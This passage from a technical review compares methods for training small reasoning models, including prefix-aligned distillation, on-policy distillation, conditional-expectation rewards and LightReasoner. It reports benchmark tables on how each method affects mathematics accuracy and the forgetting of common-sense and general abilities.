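Developers can also change the text that the student copies. Adding short solutions, or limiting reasoning traces to 25–50% of the training examples, reduces the amount of unfamiliar text. P-ALIGN, a method that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, keeps only the beginning of each trace:

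1. The student reads the first half of the teacher's trace and judges whether it contains enough to solve the problem.
2. If so, the student tries a shorter opening, and if not, a longer one. Halving the range each time, it finds the shortest sufficient opening of a 64-sentence trace in six judgements.
3. The student continues from that opening to an answer. If the answer is correct, the opening and the continuation together become a training example.

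The researchers tried this on two students, using DeepSeek-R1's traces. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | Full traces | P-ALIGN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8% | 36.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5% | 48.3% | 51.1% |

The results fit the idea that a mismatch between the teacher's writing and the student's makes traces hard to learn from, but the evidence is thin. About 90% of the Qwen2.5 student's advantage over full traces comes from four extra correct answers on two 30-problem AIME tests. P-ALIGN also changes two things at once, since its examples contain less of the teacher's text and more of the student's. Liu, Wu and colleagues did not test common sense or any student below 7 billion parameters.

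*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that training DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student on its own traces caused severe forgetting, while training it on traces that it wrote jointly with a larger teacher improved its reasoning. Unfamiliar text is therefore not the whole problem, because if it were, the student's own traces should have been the safest. Traces from the teacher alone also helped this student on several programming tests, but they made Qwen3-8B worse. The paper suggests that Qwen3-8B had more to lose because its earlier reasoning training was more thorough.

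### Letting the student write while the teacher corrects

In on-policy distillation, the teacher corrects text that the student writes. Unlike copying the teacher's traces, this gives the student practice at continuing after its own mistakes.

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects general abilities. They trained base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Seven general tests covered common sense (HellaSwag), school science, broad knowledge, trivia, instruction following and mixed reasoning. The last two columns of the table show results for students of two different teachers. Each teacher was a copy of the student's base model that had already been trained on the mathematics problems, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning.

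| Change on seven general tests (points) | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | On-policy, imitation-trained teacher | On-policy, reinforcement-trained teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −0.95 | +1.03 | −0.21 | +1.39 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −4.50 | +0.23 | −2.72 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −2.88 | +0.66 | −2.15 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | −2.83 | +0.75 | −4.14 | +0.75 |

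Both groups of on-policy students trained on text they had generated themselves, but only those with reinforcement-trained teachers consistently kept their general abilities. Training on its own text is therefore not enough to protect a student, because the student can still learn harmful habits from the teacher's corrections. This complicates the view that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because the model trains on its own text.

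The choice of teacher matters in the same way when the teacher is larger. A 7-billion-parameter teacher trained by reinforcement learning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's mathematics score by 5.3 points and its general score by 0.8. A teacher of the same size trained by imitation lowered those scores by 10.8 and 0.7 points.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much training changed each model's predictions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, imitation changed predictions on the general tests about 11 times as much as reinforcement learning. Across models and methods, forgetting was more consistently linked to the change on the general tests than to the change on mathematics.

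The smallest model lost the least from imitation, which conflicts with the idea that small models forget most. But its mathematics score also fell, by 2.4 points, so it may have learned little from the traces. The averages are also weak evidence about common sense in particular. The HellaSwag portion has only 256 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The four tests with written answers allowed between 256 and 1,024 tokens, so students that had learned to reason at length may have run out of tokens.

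On-policy training also did less harm when a 3-billion-parameter student learned to act as if it had been given a safety instruction that only its teacher could see. According to *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student kept its original accuracy on medical questions and scored about 4 points higher than a student trained on text it had not written.

Very small students can develop a new problem under on-policy distillation. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used it to train Qwen3 students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests, with each student trained and tested in the same mode.

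| Student | Thinking off, before → after | Thinking on, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 billion | 42.7% → 54.9% | 53.2% → 65.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 29.4% → 44.0% | 35.8% → 39.2% |
| 0.6 billion | 4.8% → 32.8% | 23.8% → 29.4% |

In thinking mode, the two smaller students improved much less because they stopped finishing their reasoning. The 0.6-billion-parameter student finished its reasoning in 58% of responses in the first five training steps, 11% in the next five, and 2% late in training. On problems that it answered both before and after training, its accuracy rose by 11.5 points, but the share of attempts in which it marked an answer fell by 25.1 points.

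The teacher's corrections could not repair this. The teacher usually also rated stopping as likely where the small student ended its reasoning. But in a typical response that ran on, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million, so the student had no better stopping point to learn. Training kept the stops that came after correct answers and removed most of the others. Before distillation, 52% of the 4-billion-parameter student's stops came after a correct answer, compared with only 4% of the smallest student's, so training left the smallest student with almost no stops.

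These results suggest that unfinished answers are a separate cause of the losses. On-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own text, made the smallest student more accurate when it answered, but did not teach it when to stop thinking and answer. If the student behaves the same way on everyday questions, this method would be safer with thinking off.

### Broader training subjects

Reinforcement learning does not have to use mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) describes models trained on questions from many academic subjects, with a second model checking whether each answer means the same as the reference answer. They were tested on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which includes a few tasks close to common sense. Here are the scores for versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

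| Task (score in %) | Base model | Instruction-tuned | General-Reasoner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cause and effect | 39.0 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
| Ambiguous references | 18.3 | 37.5 | 45.8 |
| Sarcasm | 11.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| Spatial reasoning | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

General-Reasoner beat its base model on all four tasks, but the instruction-tuned model did too, by similar amounts, so much of the gain may come from simply learning to answer questions. The scores are consistent with tasks of only 120 to 200 questions, so the differences between the two trained models could be due to chance. The General-Reasoner model in Huan and colleagues' audit also had a large loss on MC-TACO, the test of common sense about time, despite its training across many academic subjects.

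One obstacle to training on everyday questions is that the same correct answer can take many forms. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the model's own probabilities to give partial credit. The model writes several solutions to a question, usually 16, and the reward for one of its answers is

reward = Σ p(answer | solution) × p(reference | solution) ÷ Σ p(answer | solution)

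Both sums run over the solutions. An answer gets a high reward if the solutions that lead to it also make the reference answer likely. Suppose the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, the reference answer is "No", and the model answers "It is not deterministic". After one solution, the model assigns a probability of 8% to its own answer and 90% to "No". After another, the probabilities are 2% and 10%. The reward is (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1) ÷ (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.74, whereas an exact-match check would give zero.

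The researchers trained models either five times over on 7,500 mathematics problems or once on 50,000 university questions from other subjects. They also compared their reward with ordinary marking rules. In each pair of numbers, the first is for MMLU-Pro and the second is for SuperGPQA, another academic test.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 42.0% / 21.0% | 51.9% / 27.0% |
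| Mathematics, marking rules | 62.5% / 32.2% | 65.8% / 35.1% |
| Other subjects, marking rules | 62.3% / 32.6% | 66.6% / 37.7% |
| Mathematics, new reward | 60.8% / 32.1% | 64.8% / 35.0% |
| Other subjects, new reward | 63.8% / 35.2% | 69.7% / 38.4% |

Training on mathematics alone produced most of the improvement. Adding broader subjects raised scores by 3 to 5 points with the new reward, but made almost no difference to the smaller model when ordinary rules set the reward. This fits the view that reinforcement learning largely brings out abilities a base model already has. Both tests are academic, so they don't show whether broader training helps with everyday questions about physical events or people's feelings. The new reward could be used for everyday questions that have a reference answer, but it would not help where several answers are equally good.

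### Rewarding common-sense answers

Training on common-sense questions is the most direct remedy. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on CommonsenseQA, rewarding a model only when its final answer was correct. They ran similar experiments on grade-school mathematics and programming, and tested the models with and without reasoning as training went on.

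At first the models' reasoning grew longer and their accuracy rose. Later their reasoning grew shorter while accuracy held steady, and they performed just as well when the researchers turned reasoning off. A long chain of thought may therefore help a model learn a task but be unnecessary afterwards. That would suit common-sense questions, most of which need few steps.

Models trained on one of the three subjects improved at it but got worse at the other two once their reasoning began to shorten, and longer training made the decline worse. Rewarding common-sense answers could therefore weaken a model's mathematics, much as mathematics training can weaken its common sense. The share of correct reasoning also fell while the share of correct answers rose, so some of the gain may have come from better guessing among the options. Singh and colleagues present these patterns mostly as curves that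 combine several models and tasks, so the size of the effect on CommonsenseQA is hard to judge.

### Training on a few of the model's own tokens

A small model can also train on mathematics without losing common sense. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LightReasoner*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Its scores rose on three tests outside mathematics:

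| Test | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CommonsenseQA | 62.6% | 64.2% | +1.6 |
| HellaSwag | 46.2% | 47.4% | +1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.8% | 45.6% | +2.8 |

This method trains a model without a stronger teacher. The model, called the expert, writes the first 128 tokens of its own solution. A weaker general model with 0.5 billion parameters, called the amateur, predicts each next token from the same text. Training uses only the points where their predictions differ strongly, with a KL divergence above 0.4. These points made up about a fifth of all tokens in the researchers' analysis.

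At each of these points, the method drops tokens that the expert considers unlikely and compares the two models' probabilities for the rest:

target for a token = (expert's probability ÷ amateur's probability) ÷ the sum of these ratios

Suppose the expert gives "80" a probability of 60% and "20" a probability of 30%, while the amateur gives them 20% and 40%. The expert-to-amateur ratios are 3 and 0.75, which normalize to targets of 80% and 20%. Training on these targets raises the expert's probability for "80", which the expert already rated as more likely than "20" and the amateur rated as less likely.

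Training a student to copy a long trace raises the probability of every token the teacher wrote, including "wait" and other words the student would rarely have used. LightReasoner instead trains on about 16,000 selected tokens, all in the model's own style, and many of the changes are small. It is therefore unlikely to teach the model a new way of writing or make it continue indefinitely.

Training on the model's own text cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained the same model to imitate about 4,000 of its own correct solutions in full (about 1.8 million tokens). Its score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU fell from 49.8% to 47.7%, while LightReasoner raised it to 54.9%. They did not run this comparison on the three tests in the table, so it is unclear whether full imitation would have harmed common sense.

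The common-sense gains are also small, and the one on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The model had already specialised in mathematics, so it may have been regaining general abilities that it had partly lost. Still, small size alone does not make common-sense losses inevitable, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 70.6% on the GSM8K mathematics test with no sign of such a loss.
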